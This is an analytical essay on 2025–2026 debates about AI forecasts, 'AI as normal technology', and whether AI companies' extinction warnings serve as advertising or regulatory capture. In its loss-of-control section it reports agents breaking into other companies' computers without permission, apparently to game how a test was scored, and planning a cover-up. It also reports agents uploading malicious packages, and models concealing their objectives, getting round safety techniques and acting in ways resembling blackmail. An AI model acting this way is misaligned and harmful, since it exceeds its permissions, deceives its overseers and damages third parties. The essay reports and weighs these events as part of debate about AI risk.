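In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that software would do better within five years. Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he made the forecast. Hinton has since withdrawn it. But Narayanan notes in a slide presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the demand for radiologists does not seem to come from any identified ability at which they outperform AI. Hinton may have been roughly right about the software's abilities but wrong about how it would affect radiologists' jobs.

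Daniel Kokotajlo made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale in *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says those about its social effects mostly failed to get even the direction right, as he later conceded. It adds that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, did not happen. Almost nobody foresaw that some chatbot users would develop delusions that the chatbot encouraged.

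Company leaders' forecasts have a mixed record. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and it was not. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September, so the forecast has come true at his own company, probably one of the first places it would. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Nobody can judge that forecast until 2030, but a year later American unemployment was still below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

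Predictions of when AGI will arrive are harder to check than dated predictions about jobs or code, because the term is vague. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, does specify a "Minimal AGI". In November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The title refers to the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Some events have so far happened earlier than the scenario predicted. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, while the scenario had placed similar contracts in late 2026.

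The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has also changed its forecasts more than once. For a time, even the author who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but estimates that move by years in both directions within twenty months give a government little basis for planning.

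Promoters exaggerate more plainly about individual products than about AI as a whole. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, and did not report checking whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet. The critics still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

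In this small and uneven sample of forecasts, people who predicted rapid gains in what AI can do were often right, or early by a year or two, but those who predicted how the gains would affect jobs and elections did much worse.

### Why capability is not power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, forecasts that AI's effects will spread over decades. They present this as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, but still to be controlled by people and organisations. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

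They divide the spread of a technology into three stages, each with its own pace. The examples in this table come from a review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, and the measures come from Narayanan's slides.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new version of a language model | Benchmark scores |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Studies of whether users do better work |
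| Diffusion | Law firms adopting the tool en masse | Surveys of use, then economic statistics |

Each stage has its own causes of delay. A model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Products also need to be reliable, which benchmarks often fail to measure. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed people within hours. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better driving yields better data, but each round puts real people at risk, so the process took two decades.

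Diffusion is often the slowest stage, because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to restructure, as factories did for electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the quantity to watch is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A system that invents a promising drug still needs a regulator's approval and patients for a trial.

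In the slides, Narayanan also sorts tasks by what limits people's performance. People are limited in chess by computation, which machines have far more of, and in medical research by missing knowledge, which somebody has to gather by experiment. Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess. Mathematical proof seems quite like it, however, because Lean can check an attempt immediately, without a trial. The theorems of autumn 2026 are therefore compatible with the normal-technology view, although they could easily have surprised someone who held it.

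In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution. On that account, he expects transformative AI and disputes only that it will come within years. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for someone who also foresees chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI.

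Narayanan said in that speech that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks this exception will soon cover most cases. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will improve itself in a loop until it can do most of what they say it cannot.

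They argue that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just opens it. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include people who rarely use the tool, so they do not contradict the finding about working hours. Their reply is that hours are a poor measure too. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, which has nevertheless changed shopping a great deal.

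They also think that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm. An AI company can use its newest model as soon as it is ready, without having to satisfy a regulator or persuade a customer. If AI speeds up AI research, the feedback loop runs inside these companies, where Narayanan and Kapoor's causes of delay are weakest. This is the best point in the reply, and it has gained support since. The main evidence behind the project's shorter forecasts of November 2026 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

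In their view, self-driving took twenty years because of a flaw in present AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the task itself doesn't require that long. AI systems learn less from each mile, but future ones may learn more. This seems right about driving, but it is less convincing about drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, and call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. The reply accepts that growth will be gradual but argues that it could still be dangerous, just as Mount Everest has no sudden jumps but would be dangerous to ski down. It answers the point about superintelligence with a spoof paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human because height, weight and volume give different answers. A jumbo jet is still larger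 than a person, and a machine could likewise be clearly more intelligent than people even if different measures of intelligence disagree.

The weakest step in the reply is its claim that companies with superintelligence could use it to get past bottlenecks outside the laboratory, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that being clever gives a system power over institutions, and the reply mostly assumes that it does. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* described the same disagreement using the example of a model that can write all the code for its successor. On one view, which the speaker associated especially with Anthropic, "it's game over" at that point. On the other, the owner still has to get the model into armies, governments and companies.

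### How sceptics answered the events of 2026

Aaronson had little patience with people who dismiss AI's latest achievement as obvious and say they will reconsider after the next one. He granted that AI doom resembles an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he wrote that AI sceptics now only have to accept the front-page news, whereas religious believers have to accept prophecies in advance.

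Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, challenged AI ethics scholars from a different direction. He compared that summer's reports of agents breaking into other companies' computers to cockroaches, because when you see one there are usually more. Futrelle also wants aggressive regulation of the industry, and his article illustrates how a reader could accept everything AI ethics scholars say about corporate power and still be frightened of rogue agents.

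Gebru did not change her view in response to the new evidence. In an interview published on 5 November, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said that "magical machine gods don't exist". When journalists ask how she knows, she tells them that she is not the person they should be asking. She thinks the story is the same as ever, with more money behind it. She is entitled to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine god is coming, but her answer does not address the Navier–Stokes proof or the break-in, neither of which depends on that claim.

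Marcus, writing two days after Coxon's thread, conceded more and defended a narrower position. He thinks machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be, and that they are not trying to take over and won't be any time soon. Even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over, he argues, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. He calls the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that attempts this weak and unconvincing, and says that people who expect extinction know nothing about how wars work.

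Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker, who had doubted such scenarios in a 2018 book, declined the debate but replied in a long essay on 23 November. The essay distinguishes AI doom from AI safety, which is the ordinary work of keeping a technology from doing harm. Pinker can therefore doubt that AI will cause extinction without denying that the systems work.

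Vinsel (2026) said that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, "boring even", in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians published the day before the Riemann proof. In October, Narayanan still argued, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to know how to deal with it.

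Aaronson's complaint about moving goalposts does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor very well, because they had said in 2025, before any of these results, that a jump in capability would not by itself change society quickly. The complaint fits Bender and Hanna better, since they denied that there was any solid evidence of a path to general intelligence.

Some critics also reject the normal-technology view. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk on 23 November called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and that calling AI "normal" is a very different kind of claim, at least rhetorically.

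### Three premises that people run together

"AI is powerful" can mean that it is very capable, that it will affect society soon, or that people may lose control of it. Someone who calls a warning exaggerated may be denying any of these claims, and the evidence for each is quite different.

Sceptics who denied that AI has large capabilities have lost the argument. Their remaining case is about reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers involved seeing, such as reading a picture correctly. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so it overstates how often models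 make mistakes in everyday use. Still, the results help explain why a technology that can prove a famous theorem also needs somebody to check its work.

The economic statistics mostly favour Narayanan and Kapoor on AI's near-term effects. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. But this average can hide uneven effects. Aaronson thinks the AI singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

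His field is already reorganising. Three of his colleagues are surveying theoretical computer scientists about how one of their two main conferences should change. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) describes researchers as both fascinated and uneasy, and complains that they ask what will happen to mathematics as though they were spectators. Mathematicians can use a proof without building a factory or getting a regulator's approval, so on the normal-technology view, mathematics should adopt AI with the shortest delay. Other professions may not change as quickly.

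AI may also cause harm sooner than it brings benefits. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found AI normal in its effect on the economy but not in its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in reply that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They are still optimistic about attacks, because they think defenders can use the same tools and society can become better at absorbing shocks. So although slow productivity growth is good evidence against mass unemployment next year, it is almost no evidence about the risk of a cyberattack.

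The evidence on loss of control is recent and hard to interpret. When OpenAI first reported the Hugging Face break-in, it looked like the work of a few agents. METR's investigation, published in August, found about 1,200 of them communicating on message boards they had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test they were taking would be scored. According to Futrelle, they planned a cover-up but left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. In another incident, researchers said OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code repository, though OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

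The incidents are more worrying in one respect because these agents were not superhuman. Andreessen expected people to control AI as they control a toaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Yet in these incidents, ordinary commercial systems did things that their developers had not asked for and did not notice in time.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the METR report, wrote that, compared with earlier hacks, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and feared that later swarms would hide their tracks better. The figure is an expert's impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not keep control of any computers when people tried to remove them, and a takeover would require doing that on an enormous scale. Marcus's question about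 how a hostile machine would win is still fair, though it has become harder to claim that no machine would attempt a takeover.

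## The claim that warnings work as advertising

When Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, his employer, Anthropic, was weeks away from its initial public offering (IPO). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took his post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The two groups made opposite guesses about whether a warning hurts or helps a company's business.

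People who see AI companies' warnings as marketing think the warnings suggest two things. The first is that the product must be immensely powerful, because a weak one couldn't kill everybody. The second is that a careful company should build it, and a company that warns people sounds careful. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) relies on the first idea in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that stories of rogue agents and coming disaster generate press and impress investors. Anthropic's founders used both ideas in a letter to prospective shareholders. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic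 presented its IPO as a step towards reducing those risks.

### What each audience has to believe

A warning attracts investors only if they believe that the power is real, that it will arrive soon enough to pay off, and that the company giving the warning will collect the profits. They don't have to rule out extinction, because it would make shares in a bakery as worthless as shares in Anthropic, and so gives them no reason to prefer the bakery.

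Analysts and investors made similar remarks in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Naveen Sarma of the credit-rating firm S&P said that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". The article also gives investors a reason to welcome the danger, since companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves if AI is that threatening. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

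Smaller accidents worry investors more than extinction does. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. An accident like that would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not those of an unrelated business, such as a bakery. Investors may therefore disregard warnings about extinction but still worry when a company says that its models misbehave.

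To buy a product, customers have to believe it will do a particular job. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can handle some work emails. The inference is weak, because something can kill millions of people, as a virus can, without being able to do office work. A hospital that hears about models escaping their developers' control has a reason to keep them away from its records. Warnings make more sense as a pitch to customers who fear attack, such as a bank that wants to find the security flaws in its software before criminals do.

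Recruits have to believe that joining the company makes the danger smaller. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). But a warning can also persuade people to leave, and Coxon hoped his would make other researchers reconsider what they were doing.

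### What a warning costs

A company that publicly warns its product may cause a catastrophe will find it hard to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen one. It may also be unable to insure against one. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

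Warnings also attract the government's attention. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors expect doom talk to backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's.

Anthropic has already lost a large customer because it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By June 2026 the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off those models (Fortune, 2026). The loss came from a restriction rather than a warning, but a company that only wanted to sound careful could have accepted the military's terms.

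Many people also dislike AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who told people AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and points out that the enormous investments in it will pay off only if people adopt it throughout their lives.

If warnings are good advertising in spite of these costs, one would expect the following:

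1. Companies warn more when they are raising money.
2. The companies that benefit most from AI warn most.
3. Warnings raise valuations.

### Warning while raising money

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The same month it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on the possibility of AI improving itself beyond human control. In September Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic sold its shares in November, so the timing fits well with the claim that warnings work as advertising.

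But Anthropic has rarely stopped raising money, so almost any warning it gives will coincide with fundraising. It had raised $141 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There were also other reasons for alarm in 2026. After the summer's break-ins began, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

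OpenAI's history fits the prediction worse. In December 2024 the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed what technology executives had said about extinction, in The Obsolete Newsletter. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. But in November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay he did not mention extinction and named only one downside, disruption to jobs. By then OpenAI was a much larger business with much higher costs. Amodei also published a long essay on AI's benefits that autumn, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer.

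Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on both men as their companies grew, though he allows that they may simply have changed their minds. One of his readers objected that Altman's record would also fit someone who used fear to win early support and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. The objection is fair, but it changes what the advertising claim predicts. If a company can raise money by frightening people at one stage and reassuring them at another, we can learn very little from the timing of its warnings.

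### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at getting round safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. An expert quoted in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

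American companies have to disclose their risks before going public. Disclosure also protects them, because shareholders who lose money cannot easily complain that they weren't warned. So the 93 pages of risk disclosures don't show that Anthropic thinks danger is attractive to investors.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, had the opposite complaint. In his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks it wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic's leaders believed that warnings of doom help sell shares, it is surprising that they were so restrained in the one document meant to sell them, though their lawyers may be part of the reason.

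Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's business plan also helps the critics. He says the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic presented this plan to investors in October, after describing self-improving AI to the public as a possible danger in June. Even if Anthropic was honest both times, anyone who believed the June report had reason to fear the company and to buy its shares.

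OpenAI's IPO filing would make a useful comparison, but the company filed confidentially, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, and by September its plans for a share sale had slipped towards 2027.

### Who warns and who doesn't

Lovely began his survey by arguing that if talk of extinction helps the technology industry, the executives with the most to gain should be the keenest to promote it. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. The market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

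Yet Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology firm who said explicitly that AI might cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped". Tim Cook of Apple asked for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but few people saw the segment.

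According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. He had a great deal to gain from AI, and he evidently thought the warnings were bad for business.

The survey is one journalist's collection of public remarks, and it has exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Critics could also reply that Lovely looked at the wrong beneficiaries. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and cash, while a young company with no profits needs people to believe in its future. That would explain why the warnings came from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Microsoft and Amazon. The explanation fits Google DeepMind less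 well, because its leaders have also warned of extinction even though Google is profitable.

In 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that AI leaders who talked of one must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He told CBS News that such predictions were irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). By October he was the best-known opponent of the warnings, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). Huang had a commercial motive too, because Nvidia sells chips to every company in the AI race and would lose sales if the race slowed.

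Senior people at OpenAI became more alarmed again. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was risky to race towards models that build their own successors. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work there and had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Amodei now puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Several senior researchers at Meta signed the July letter, but their signatures are weak evidence of Zuckerberg's own view, and Lovely's quotations from the heads of Meta, Google and Microsoft are now at least two years old.

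On the whole, the evidence contradicts this prediction. The companies that profit most from selling chips and computing power mostly play down the danger, and the loudest warnings come from two companies whose founders already held these views.

### What happens to valuations

Economists normally use an event study to find out whether an announcement raises a company's value. They compare the change in its share price from just before the announcement to just after with the movement of the whole market. Nobody appears to have published an event study of doom warnings. One would have been hard to do until November 2026, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price.

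The closest evidence on this claim comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered. She then tested whether shares that tend to move with each kind of news earn higher returns, which would suggest that investors demand extra return for holding them. Only news classified as misinformation had a reliable effect. The most exposed shares earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But coverage of AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, drove most of the peaks in that category, so Shen thinks investors were responding to how clear the rules were. Her method produced no measure for news about AI systems failing or escaping control. If her interpretation is right, investors care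 about AI risk partly because of what governments might do about it, and that possible government response is one drawback of issuing a warning.

Anthropic's IPO is only one case, and many factors affected its price. The company sold its shares at $83. They rose above $111 and ended the first day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). That was about a third less than the $2 trillion people had talked of in September, even though the warnings received more attention than ever that autumn.

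Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gives other reasons for the fall in the share price, including heavy debt and spending on data centres, and a scandal at Nvidia that ended in Huang's resignation. Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Perhaps the price would have been even lower without the warnings. They did not stop investors from buying, since Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described the IPO as the largest public share offering ever. Investors also had a more ordinary reason to buy, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers.

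A frightening story about AI may have moved markets in February 2026, when the firm Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI rapidly disrupts many businesses. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thought it might have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index, though he cautioned that nobody can be sure why markets move on a given day. An investor's optimistic reply got 1.1 million views but hardly moved the market, according to The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026). Frightening stories seem to have more effect than hopeful ones, as the marketing theory requires. But Citrini's scenario was about the economy rather than extinction, and stock prices fell.

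### Newport's dilemma

Some critics object to such warnings regardless of their effect on share prices, because they think the companies have no honourable way to give them. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls them "doom trolling". Writing in June 2026, after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, he asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. In his example, Ford adds that this would be bad, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist.

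Newport then argues that if AI companies believe their products may wreck the economy or kill everyone, they must stop at once and use all their resources to stop the other companies too. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders and should be ashamed. He wants them to behave like makers of ordinary consumer products, explaining the benefits and promising that they don't intend to cause catastrophic harm.

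Most people in the industry may only partly believe in the danger. According to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That uncertainty is a weak defense for the companies because, as Axios also observes, almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, however unsure the engineers were about the figure.

The developers' main answer is that if they stopped, "less responsible" competitors, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic called them, would build superintelligence anyway. The hypothetical Ford in Newport's analogy gives the same excuse, which sounds absurd because Ford could protect its own customers by not selling them trucks. But if superintelligence endangers everyone no matter who builds it, a company that quits alone can't protect even its own customers.

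Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends on how it affects its rivals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the most careful company quits and 15% if it stays. Then it should stay, even though the risk is still high. But if its presence makes the others hurry, so that the chance rises to 25%, it should quit. Nobody has measured this effect, and every company has a reason to assume that it is the careful one.

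Newport's demand that people who believe the warnings try to stop everyone else is harder to evade. Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies, nine days after OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its research unilaterally. Both companies are acting as they would if they sincerely wanted a collective slowdown and could not get one, but they would act in much the same way if they liked the idea of a slowdown and never expected to have to make one.

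### Evidence of sincerity

Some of the evidence that the warnings are sincere predates the companies. Altman published his blog post in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Lovely thinks what the founders said a decade ago was probably close to what they believed at the time. Researchers outside these companies were also worried before the AI boom. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

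Lovely also asked an employee at a leading AI company whether the founders of the major companies took extinction seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant", answered that it was "usually" quite a genuine concern. This is one unnamed insider vouching for others in the same industry, though it matches Lovely's own experience of reporting on AI. Google co-founder Larry Page hasn't used the risk of extinction to sell anything, although Lovely reports from several sources that he privately thinks AI could kill everyone but dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist".

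Actions are usually better evidence than words, especially when they are expensive. Economists call an action a costly signal if its expense would probably deter someone insincere. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before the company went public. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thinks this protects him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the IPO. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up less than a founder would have, but he also left a well-paid job.

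Forlini also reports the complaint that Coxon produced no documents or examples of wrongdoing. That makes it harder to judge whether he is right about the companies, but it doesn't make him less sincere.

The sincerity of people who stayed in their jobs, such as Hubinger, is harder to judge. If warnings hurt a company, he risked harming his employer just before the most important sale in its history, which suggests that he meant what he wrote. But if warnings work as advertising, his post did Anthropic no harm. So before anyone can use the post as evidence of his sincerity, they have to know which is true, and that is the point in dispute.

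### What could count against Serazio

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that they can be both alarmist and advertising. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, so Coxon's lost shares don't count against it. On his view, a sincere witness is more convincing.

The argument is sensible within limits, but it makes the theory hard to test. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In their own adverts, companies seem to prefer presenting AI as a friendly helper rather than a possible threat to human survival. Serazio can explain this too, since he thinks people must first believe that AI is powerful and then accept it into their lives. One of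 Newport's readers recalled that oil companies hid the harm their products did, and another replied that AI companies were publicising harm for the same purpose, to raise their value. If frightening messages, reassuring messages and silence all count as selling, nothing a company does could be evidence against the theory.

Researchers could test how extinction warnings affect different audiences. They could give professional investors the same company accounts and product descriptions, add a warning for a randomly chosen half, and ask what they would pay for the shares. They could run similar experiments with people who buy software for hospitals and banks, and with engineers choosing between job offers. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can also track how the price moves when one of its scientists makes a frightening statement. Reactions may well differ by audience.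 A fund manager might bid more for the company after reading the warning, while a hospital might decide to buy from another supplier.

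## The claim that warnings win rules that favour large AI companies

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks some large technology companies spread fear of AI to get rid of competitors. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quoted him in late 2023 as saying that these companies were creating fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and modify. If he is right, the companies want to frighten lawmakers more than customers.

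### How a safety rule could protect the companies it covers

In regulatory capture through fear, people alarmed about AI would ask the government to act, and it would respond by requiring licences, tests or audits. Every developer would then need lawyers, testers and paperwork, and much of this costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. As TheWrap pointed out, large companies have compliance departments for this and startups do not. Some startups would close or sell themselves to a bigger company, and the survivors would face less competition.

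If the rules cost each developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The large company might gladly pay $5 million if the rules drove a few dozen such startups out of business.

Developers of open models could be even worse off. Many earn nothing from a model they give away, and they cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. If a law held them responsible for everything users did with those copies, hiring compliance staff would not protect them.

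This depends on the rule covering small developers. If it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup in the example pays nothing and the large company still pays $5 million. The startup might worry about crossing the threshold, but by then the $5 million cost would be only 1% of its revenue.

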